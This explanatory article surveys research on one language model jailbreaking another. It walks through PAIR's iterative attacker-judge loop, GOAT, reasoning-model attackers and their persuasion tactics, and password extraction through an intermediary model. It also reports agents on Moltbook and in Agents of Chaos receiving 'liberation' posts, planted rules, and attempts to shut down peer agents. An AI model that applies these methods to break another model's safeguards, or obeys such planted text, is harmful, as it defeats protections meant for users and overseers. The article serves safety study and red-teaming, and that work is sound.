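# AI-to-AI jailbreaking: how one language model gets another to break its guidelines

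## 2023: one model is set to break another

In AI-to-AI jailbreaking, one language model gets another to do something its guidelines forbid. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's guidelines are the limits its developer trained into it, plus any standing instructions from the business that deploys it. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to break these guidelines. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Within a year, researchers were using other language models to write them.

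### Why text can undo a refusal

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using a very large and varied collection of writing, then to follow instructions, and then for safety. In safety training, people or other models rate the model's replies, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely, such as refusals to help with a crime. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model predicts each next word from all the text so far, including the user's message, so wording that makes it less likely to start with an apology also makes it less likely to refuse.

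In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined the attack as replacing a prompt P, which the model would refuse, with an altered prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. They proposed two reasons why this works. The first is competing objectives. Following instructions and staying safe can conflict, and a clever prompt makes refusing the less favored choice. For example, a user might ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model obeys, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow. When they changed the opening to a plain "Hello!", the effect disappeared. The second reason is mismatched generalization. Safety training is much narrower than the original training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. At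 least one of their attacks succeeded on each of the 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing.

That is good evidence that the two ideas are useful for making jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a leading hypothesis about a poorly understood problem.

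People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had typed them. According to *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), a jailbreak defeats the model's own safety mechanisms, while an injection exploits weak controls in the application around it. A hidden line that tells an email assistant to forward a message can be harmless as a request, but it comes from the wrong person. The two overlap a good deal in agents, which are models that can act through tools and often keep a memory between conversations. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider planted instructions in a file that an agent consulted for its rules, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents and shared the doctored file with them.

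### Who starts it

One model can lead another to break its guidelines in three situations. In a directed attack, a person uses one model (the attacker model) to jailbreak another (the target model). In an infectious jailbreak, a person makes one harmful input and the agents pass it on, as with the doctored image in *Agent Smith* (2024). Peer influence needs no attacker, and an agent's behavior changes because of what the agents around it say or do. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, which is probably closest to peer influence.

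These cases support different conclusions, but the literature doesn't always separate them. The survey *SoK* (2026), for example, has a single class for agent-to-agent jailbreaks that includes both a method that uses attacker agents to rewrite other agents' roles and one that plants self-copying text in agents' memories. A high success rate in a directed attack shows that the target breaks its guidelines under pressure and that the attacker model follows instructions to apply that pressure. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 provide little evidence about whether either model would do anything similar unasked.

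### From bulk questions to a feedback loop

Developers look for failures in their own models by attacking them, a practice known as red teaming. Doing this by hand takes a lot of labour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks, a large number for people to write by hand. Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had used a one-line prompt to get half a million test questions from a model.

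Perez and colleagues had one model write questions and the target answer them, then used a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) to flag the offensive answers. The target was a DeepMind chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, 18,444 in all. They then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target's reply was offensive, and the rate rose above 40%. But the question-writer was mostly repeating one trick, with 78% of its questions now containing the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The researchers also found that in longer dialogues, one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

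This was not quite jailbreaking. A hand-written prompt placed before the dialogue set the chatbot's behavior, so there was little trained refusal to get around, and most of the questions were harmless in themselves. The basic method also gave the question-writing model no chance to see a failed attempt and try again.

Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, added that feedback. Their algorithm, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), needs only black-box access, meaning that it can send the target messages and read the replies but can't look inside. Besides the attacker and the target there is a judge model, which scores how far each reply counts as a jailbreak. A run goes like this:

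1. The researchers give the attacker a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the target does not see. It names the forbidden behaviour, gives the words with which the target's reply should ideally begin, and explains the scoring, with examples.
2. The attacker writes a short note on what went wrong last time and how to improve, followed by a new prompt.
3. The target receives that prompt alone and replies.
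4. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score from 1 (a refusal, or beside the point) to 10 (a full and detailed violation). GPT-4 was the judge in the 2023 experiments, and only a 10 counted.
5. On a 10 the search stops. On anything lower, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker, which repeats step 2 until it reaches the limit.

Several of these streams run in parallel, each with its own history. Chao and colleagues used 20 streams of up to three steps for each forbidden behaviour, so the target received at most 60 messages. They chose many short streams because most successes came on the first or second message, and because the attacker tended to repeat itself in very long streams.

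In an example with invented scores, a run has four streams and a limit of three steps, which allows 12 queries. The first round scores 1, 1, 3 and 1. In the third stream, the attacker's note records that the target discussed the topic but stayed vague, and its next prompt keeps the same pretext while pressing for detail. The second round scores 1, 4 and 10, and the 10 ends the search. Counted message by message, that is seven queries. If the streams run in parallel, the fourth stream's second message has already been sent, and the count is eight. Each query also takes one call to the attacker and one to the judge, so eight queries mean 24 model calls. The published averages must use the message-by-message count, since most of them are below 20 even though 20 streams were available.

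In step 3, each prompt reaches the target as the opening message of a new conversation, so only the attacker has a record of earlier attempts. The attacker can refine its message, but it can't build trust over several turns or get the target to agree to something small and then ask for more. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, single this out as a difference from their own attacks, in which the target can see the whole exchange.

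### What PAIR achieved

The test set was 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The attacker was Vicuna, an open chat model derived from Meta's Llama 2. The last two columns below show transfer, or how often prompts that worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna also worked on the model in that row.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success | Transfer from GPT-4 | Transfer from Vicuna |
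|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 | 60% | – |
| Llama-2 | 10% | 33.8 | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | – | 6% |
| Claude-1 | 6% | 28.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 6% | 17.7 | 0% | 0% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | 27% | 18% |

These figures describe models that their makers have long since replaced. The 6% for each Claude model represents three successes in 50 requests. A 2024 revision of the paper used 100 requests, 30 streams and a yes-or-no judge in its main tests, so those results aren't directly comparable with these. The revision also reprints the PaLM-2 figures under the name Gemini.

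The percentages are also easy to misread, because an attack success rate can be either the share of test items that the attacker eventually cracks or the share of single attempts that work. PAIR reports the share of items. It jailbroke GPT-4 on 31 of 50 requests, after an average of 16.6 messages each, and presumably used all 60 messages on each of the other 19. That makes about 1,650 messages for 31 successes, or roughly one in fifty. GPT-4 therefore refused nearly every individual message but still complied with most of the requests. This is a problem for defenders because an automated attacker can easily send 60 messages.

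PAIR's main rival at the time was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the target's internals to find a string of near-gibberish that makes the target comply when added to a request. GCG succeeded far more often than PAIR on Llama-2, at 54%, and about as often on Vicuna. But it took around 150 minutes per success, compared with about five for PAIR, and it couldn't attack closed models directly. PAIR's prompts also transferred to other models better than GCG's, but those found on Vicuna still worked on GPT-4 only 6% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's. PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 transferred much more often, except to Llama-2 and Claude. Chao and colleagues suggest that ordinary language exploits weaknesses many models share, and that companies may already have patched their models against GCG's strings, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

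In a side experiment against PaLM-2, removing the written note on how to improve lowered PAIR's success rate from 72% to 56%, so some of PAIR's strength seems to come from the attacker reasoning about its failures and not just from repeated tries. In another, also against PaLM-2, success fell to 58% when GPT-3.5 replaced Vicuna as the attacker, although GPT-3.5 was stronger on general benchmarks. One of the researchers' guesses is that Vicuna lacked some of GPT-3.5's safeguards and was more willing to use unethical approaches. If that's right, an attacker model's own guidelines helped protect the target.

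### Bargaining, and working through a go-between

In October 2023, a hackathon on multi-agent safety run by Apart Research produced two small studies in which the models did hold conversations. In *Jailbreaking is Incentivized in LLM-LLM Interactions*, Sheshadri, Brinkmann and Levoso had one model sell goods to another. They had trained the seller, a version of GPT-3.5, to give in whenever a message ended with a certain sentence, and they told the buyer about it. In their sample dialogues, GPT-4 paid $900 for a $1,000 television when it didn't know about the sentence and $500 when it did. A buyer trained on examples of the trick later used it without a reminder and came up with variants that also worked. This is more interesting than the price cut, which isn't surprising because the researchers planted the weakness and told the buyer to exploit it.

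The other study, *Second-order Jailbreaks* by Terekhov, Graux and colleagues, tested whether an attack could pass through a third model. The researchers worried that a confined AI might talk to someone who can't release it but knows someone who can. They modelled this as a game in which one model, Alice, is told to get a password of eight random letters from another, Bob, and is allowed to lie. In the simple version the two talk directly. In the "second-order" version Alice can reach Bob only through a third model, Charlie, which is either curious about the password, neutral, or a defender instructed to keep it from Alice. Each game lasted at most 50 prompts.

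In the direct game, stronger models got the password more easily, and a clever Alice could get it by asking indirect questions even when Bob had instructions to keep it secret. In the game with a go-between, GPT-4 played Alice, GPT-3.5 played Charlie, and either GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B, a small open model, played Bob. GPT-4 sometimes got the password with ploys such as faking a security audit or urgency, and the workshop version of *Second-order Jailbreaks* reports that it succeeded even when Charlie had instructions to prevent this. A curious Charlie helped Alice on average, but a neutral one helped much less when Bob was GPT-3.5, which surprised the team.

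It's hard to conclude more from these results than that such an attack can work. The hackathon report shows its success rates in bar charts but doesn't state how many games they're based on. The three versions of Charlie aren't cleanly comparable either, because Alice's instructions changed with Charlie's role, and only the curious Charlie could choose whom to speak to next. The rules also favoured Alice, because Bob in the direct game and Charlie in every role were told never to refuse to talk, so even the defender couldn't protect the password by ending the conversation.

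## 2024 to early 2026: attacks by conversation

PAIR sent each prompt to the target in a new conversation. From 2024, more researchers kept the whole exchange in the target's context, so the attacker could lead up to its request gradually. Once the target has partly answered a question, it is also more likely to continue.

The transcript can also work against the attacker, since a refusal stays in it and makes another refusal more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues noticed this while building STAR, a test method described in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026). So their program replaced each refusal in the stored history with a harmless filler reply before sending the next message. Someone typing into a chat window can't edit the history like that, so STAR isn't quite a test of ordinary conversation.

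Attacks that use more turns aren't always stronger. When Li and colleagues compared existing methods on GPT-4o, CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task and needs only one message, succeeded on 70.5% of requests. Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, succeeded on 46%, PAIR on 39%, and another conversational method on 17.5%. The gap between PAIR and Crescendo was much larger on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where PAIR succeeded on 3% and Crescendo on 50%.

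### Attackers that choose their own tactics

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker model at Meta that was given seven known tricks, such as inventing a fictional scenario or telling the target to avoid its usual refusal phrases. Before each message, the attacker wrote down what it had observed, how it interpreted that and which trick to use next, but the target saw only the message. The attacker had been trained to be helpful whatever the request, so its own guidelines didn't stop it. Each request was tried in ten conversations of at most five turns, and counted as a success if any of them produced an unsafe reply. GOAT succeeded on 97% of 100 requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker with a 20% chance of success in each conversation would score about 89% on this measure.

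Most commercial models refuse to help attack another model. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, got around this by jailbreaking the attacker first. They developed prompts that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a red teamer, and the same prompts worked on nearly every other model they tried. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 requests, and OpenAI's o3 jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 60.5%. Each attacker had up to ten attempts with its own plan and ten more with each of eight strategies from human experts. No attacker produced a useful attack on the first attempt, before seeing how the target responded.

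Two models didn't work as attackers. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept reverting to refusals, and DeepSeek-R1 responded as if the harmful request were addressed to it and refused.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

Hagendorff and colleagues tried a simpler setup in a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. Their attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before they reply. Each received one system prompt with the harmful goal, suggested persuasion strategies, and advice on spreading the attack over several turns and handling refusals. The conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns with no further help from the researchers.

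The test set was 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. Each of four attackers tried every request on each of nine targets, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The judges' average scores closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies, but the judges agreed only moderately with one another on the exact score. One limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge.

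The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. With ten turns in each pairing, every request had 360 chances to draw one. The percentage is easy to mistake for the share of conversations that succeeded, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, repeats it as an "overall success rate" without explaining it.

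The results for individual models are more informative. The intervals come from the August 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% | 81–95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.14% | 77–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.86% | 7–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% | 81–95% |
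| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71.43% | 60–81% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.43% | 50–72% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34.29% | 24–46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.86% | 23–45% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.86% | 1–10% |

Even these figures take the best result across several models. R1's 90% is the share of requests for which it got a top-scoring response from at least one of nine targets, and DeepSeek-V3's 90% is the share for which at least one of four attackers got such a response from it. The widths of the intervals are consistent with this reading, since a sample of 70 would give intervals that wide.

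At most about 1,150 of the 2,520 conversations, fewer than half, can have reached the top score. This rough ceiling leaves out each target's conversations on requests where it resisted every attacker, and Qwen3's conversations on requests where it failed with every target. The top score was rarer among single replies, at 7.89% for cybercrime, where it was most common, and 2.31% for drugs.

### How the attackers persuaded, and how they failed

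The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of cases. They presented the request as education or research in 69% and as hypothetical in 66%. They used technical jargon in 44%, often at great length. A model labelled each message separately, so these figures leave out tactics that unfolded over several turns, such as gradual escalation.

Most of these techniques were already in the system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity from the attackers beyond it. When they cut the prompt to a brief instruction to jailbreak the target, the attacker didn't appear able to succeed. The "autonomous" in their title therefore means that nobody steered the conversation once it had begun, though the models still needed a person to give them the goal and most of the techniques.

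The attackers behaved differently after a successful jailbreak. R1 often stopped, either because it recognised the harmful answer and refused to continue or because it drifted into summarising what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking questions, while Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail. Qwen3 rarely succeeded. It often explained its tactics to the target, despite instructions not to, and sometimes mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. R1 had made a similar mistake in the test by Kritz and colleagues but was the most successful attacker here, so a poor result may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

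In one of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the target models. Average harm scores stayed near or below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3, the worst performer, gave answers with the top harm score to only about 4% of requests. This is good evidence that the conversations caused the jailbreaks, though it doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having ten tries.

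In the other control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was the attacker, with the same system prompt. On a random subset of the requests, it got four top-scoring replies out of 900, and the average harm score was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for R1 in the main experiment. The researchers' conclusion that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates seems too strong, because Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and averaged only 0.55, less than DeepSeek-V3. GOAT had also done well with a general-purpose model instructed to write out its thoughts before each message. Reasoning probably helps, but testing one non-reasoning attacker with one prompt can't show that it's necessary.

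### A protective suffix

The researchers also tested a defense. They added a fixed instruction to the end of every message the target received, to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated something harmful. This makes the target check the whole conversation each time, which makes gradual escalation easier to detect.

When R1 attacked using ten randomly chosen requests, five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring answer. At the rates in the main experiment, which covered all four attackers, 900 replies would have included between 21 and 71 such answers, depending on the subject. The average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. The average peak score fell proportionally less, from 4.019 to 2.552, so the targets were still giving partly harmful answers.

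Hagendorff and colleagues didn't measure how much the suffix reduces the model's helpfulness. A model with this instruction might refuse a nurse's question about overdoses or stop helping altogether after one badly worded message. They also tested the suffix against only one attacker, and someone who knew about it could write a system prompt to get around it.

### Does better reasoning make other models less safe?

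Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models get better at reasoning, they get better at undermining the safety of other models. Each new generation could therefore make earlier ones less safe, an effect the researchers call alignment regression.

The paper's own experiment is weak evidence for such a trend. It used four attackers from roughly the same period, one of which mostly failed, and it didn't compare success rates across model generations. The results for the resistant targets also fit poorly with the stronger version of the claim. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to two of 70 requests, and Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with no special reasoning training, resisted far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developers' safety training seems more likely to explain that ranking than general ability does.

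Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the relation between attacker and target more directly, with over 600 pairings. They first trained 22 open models not to refuse, using about 1,500 harmful examples, so that differences in how often the attackers refused wouldn't distort the comparison. These models attacked 29 targets with four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

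Average success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's exam score. But it also fell as the target's score rose, and fell quickly once the target was stronger than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score s, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). They defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their median fit across targets, leaving out a few outliers, was:

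log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When both models have the same exam score, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, the gap is about 0.9 and the rate is 68%. If the scores are reversed, the rate is 9%. These rates are for the best of the four methods, with up to 25 tries at each request.

This supports part of the regression claim. A model already in use becomes easier to jailbreak when a stronger attacker comes out, especially an open one whose safeguards anyone can remove. But new targets improve too, and if attackers and targets improve equally in log-odds, the curve predicts no change.

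Kritz and colleagues have some evidence that attackers have been gaining on defenders. They had models attack copies of themselves on 50 requests, and over twelve months the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% each for Gemini and OpenAI models. If success depended only on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, the rate would have stayed flat. The rise may partly reflect how bad the older models were at attacking, since a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards were strong.

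The gap also doesn't account for safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues think the Llama 2 models resisted because they refused too readily, sometimes turning down harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B because it had apparently been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Attackers' scores on the social science parts of the exam predicted their success better than their scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on psychological insight, as human con artists do. This is plausible, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion, and stronger models score higher on nearly every part of it.

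Training a model specifically to attack can also make it a stronger attacker than its general ability implies. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) updated the attacker's parameters during the attack on each request, which raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4% with the same limit of 120 samples. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacker trained to choose and order persuasion tactics over several turns had an average success rate of 87.3% across four targets. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* also describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might not capture such gains, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. This is less of a problem for Red-TTT, which trains on the target it is attacking.

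### Longer conversations and newer targets

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried conversations longer than ten turns, but success rates did not improve, perhaps because most of their attackers had peaked before the tenth turn. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model played both roles, so neither side was more capable. One copy was told to keep pursuing a harmful goal throughout a long conversation, while the other answered as an ordinary assistant.

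Between 85% and 100% of the assistant's first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. The share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and to 15–44% by the 51st. Most of the decline came early. For GPT-OSS-20B on one request, the safe share dropped from 90% to 46% over the first six replies, then to 28% over the next 45.

The attacker's messages generally became safer during the long conversations while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history contributed to the decline, since the latest message alone wouldn't explain it. But Salmani and Lewis caution that an innocent-looking follow-up, such as a request to continue, can still serve the harmful goal. The study also used only two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons, and a single judge model. It shows that safety can wear down over a long conversation,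 but not how often this happens with other requests or in larger models.

In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer targets with short conversations. Their method, BLUEPRINT, invents a consistent situation, including who is asking and why, and combines 18 persuasive cues over up to four turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 was both attacker and judge throughout, so only the target changed. The table gives the share of 80 harmful requests for which each method succeeded, including their reruns of two older methods.

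| Target | BLUEPRINT | PAIR | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 46.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 43.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 75.0% | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 queries per request for BLUEPRINT, but this counts only the conversation it selected. The search could try 24 versions of up to four turns each, for a maximum of 96 queries. The methods also ran with different budgets, so the columns aren't a fair comparison of their strength.

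The differences between targets are more useful, and they again don't simply follow capability. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, resisted BLUEPRINT better than GPT-5.1 did, but CodeAttack, which uses no persuasion, jailbroke GPT-OSS-120B on 52.5% of requests. Chen and colleagues found that making the request concrete and easy to carry out mattered most, while some appeals to legitimacy made the attack less effective. That is a little surprising, because Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers often claimed an educational purpose. Newer models may have become less susceptible to such claims.

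OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1 and trained at least one of them against an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that learned to find new prompt injections through self-play, in which models improve by competing. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the researchers call their most robust model yet against prompt injection. Resistance to hidden instructions may not carry over to pressure from another model in a long, friendly conversation.

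## 2024 to early 2026: what was seen in shared chat rooms and networks

In the attacks described so far, a researcher usually told one model to jailbreak another. Other people have put several models in shared chat rooms or networks without telling them to do this, and watched how they affected each other.

### Act I

Act I was a 2024 project on Discord, a chat platform, in which people and language models talked in the same channels. Its organiser, who goes by ampdot, described it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. Any member, human or model, could start a conversation and choose whom to answer. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B Instruct. Base models, which have been trained only to predict text, also took part by playing characters.

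Ampdot reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals spread to other agents, including the base models. This is expected, since a refusal left in the transcript makes another more likely, as the developers of STAR also noticed. But some agents that ampdot calls "jailbroken" became more resistant to refusals after seeing Sonnet's and reflecting on them.

The appeal doesn't describe one model talking another out of a refusal. It offers a few anecdotes, with no count of how often refusals spread. People were always present, typically three or four on a given day, so it's hard to know which changes came from the models and which from someone steering them. One of the project's stated aims was to explore what models do when jailbroken, so the "jailbroken" agents may not have been jailbroken by other models.

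### The "liberation" posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that looks much like Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, a lasting memory and messaging apps. An OpenClaw agent checks the site at set intervals and decides whether to post.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied an archive of the first nine days, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched the text for patterns matching seven types of attack, such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract data. The search flagged 15,915 cases, about 3% of everything written. Prompt injection made up 3.7% of these cases, while social engineering, which manipulates the reader instead of exploiting a technical flaw, made up 31.9%.

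In one social engineering post, an account named EnronEnjoyer openly urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines, and presented this as liberation from humans. The post drew 3,457 comments and a score of 719,000. Among responses to attack posts in general, 17.0% engaged with the ideas as philosophy, 7.5% were defensive, such as warnings or reports, and 4.9% were compliant. Most of the rest were neutral. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training models to be thoughtful in conversation also makes them more susceptible to attacks framed as philosophy.

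The figures don't support that. An agent that discusses a post about autonomy hasn't obeyed it, and even the 4.9% that complied are known to have done so only in words, because the archive doesn't record what agents did afterwards on their owners' machines. One anonymous poster came closer to a real test by hiding an instruction in a post for agents to reply with the word "pineapple" and their username, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many did.

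Pattern matching is also an imprecise way to find attacks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It can't reliably distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one. For example, the post they use to illustrate prompt injection reported a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it by sending 50 votes at once.

That flaw makes the scores hard to trust. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts scored 309.3 on average, six times the 51.3 for normal posts, and take this as a sign that the site rewarded attacks. But EnronEnjoyer's post alone would add at least 45 points to the average for attack posts.

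*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone, MilkMan and WinWard, as a bot farm. Between them, the first three wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts. When two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Nearly all their activity fell on February 5, the last day of Zhang and colleagues' data, and they wrote 28% of the comments in that data. More than half of all comments were exact copies of a template, and one musing text appeared 10,637 times. Where that text appeared under an attack post, it may well have been counted as philosophical engagement.

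### How far the agents acted on their own

Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity in the same ten-minute windows. Posting also peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were often prompting their agents. According to Li, security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

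Li tried to identify the independent agents by when they posted. An agent on its own schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours give well over 1. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced.

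The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake on schedule and still post unevenly. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its expected score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups would score about 0.7, which would put it in the middle group even without any human help.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, which reset every agent's login. But Li gives two conflicting accounts of what followed. In one, the irregular agents came back first because the regular ones had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. In the other, the regular agents came back first because they needed no manual help. The exact split between autonomous and human-run agents is therefore uncertain, though timing isn't the only evidence of heavy human involvement.

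An agent that posts unprompted still works from files that a person wrote. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs describes how these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A sample set of these files in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tells the agent not to follow instructions in other agents' posts, and to disengage if another agent tries to get it to do something unusual. If an agent with those rules ignores a liberation post, it is following its owner's instructions. Another owner could write a rebellious character, and that agent's enthusiasm for the same post wouldn't show that the post had persuaded it.

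10a Labs classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but most of these were in a "manipulative" category that it warns may be too broad, and only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious. It argues that for security it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote a harmful post, since either can trick the agents that read it. That seems right for an attack that agents pass on, but for peer influence it matters a lot who wrote the post, because a person posting through an agent's account isn't a peer.

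### Whether the agents changed each other

Later studies of Moltbook disagree about how much agents adapt to feedback and to each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents interacted a great deal, but their posts drifted only modestly, they didn't adjust to feedback, and direct exchanges didn't make them more alike. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and moved further from the personality their owners had given them. Hostile early posts in a thread also led to more conflict in later replies.

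The finding on hostility is easy to reconcile with the first study. A commenter's reply depends on the thread, so a hostile opening can affect the replies below it without changing how those agents behave elsewhere. The findings on feedback are harder to reconcile, and inflated votes also make the feedback difficult to interpret.

Neither study shows that agents got others to break their guidelines. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) is more relevant, and its result is mildly reassuring. Posts with risky instructions were more likely to draw objections from other agents than posts with other instructions. But this study also measured only what agents wrote, and it suggests using records of what they did in future work.

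There were also few long exchanges in which the gradual persuasion that worked in the laboratory could take place. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, only 0.09% were two or more levels further down, and no thread went deeper than four levels. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers far more comments, 2.2 million from the first 12 days, and includes threads up to 31 levels deep. Three extra days are unlikely to explain the difference, so Zhang and colleagues' archive probably missed many conversations. Long exchanges were still rare in the larger archive.

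### Six agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. The researchers could see what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and lasting memories, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instructions.

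The later version of *Agents of Chaos* notes that this setup went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single success was enough to show one, so the study gives no failure rates.

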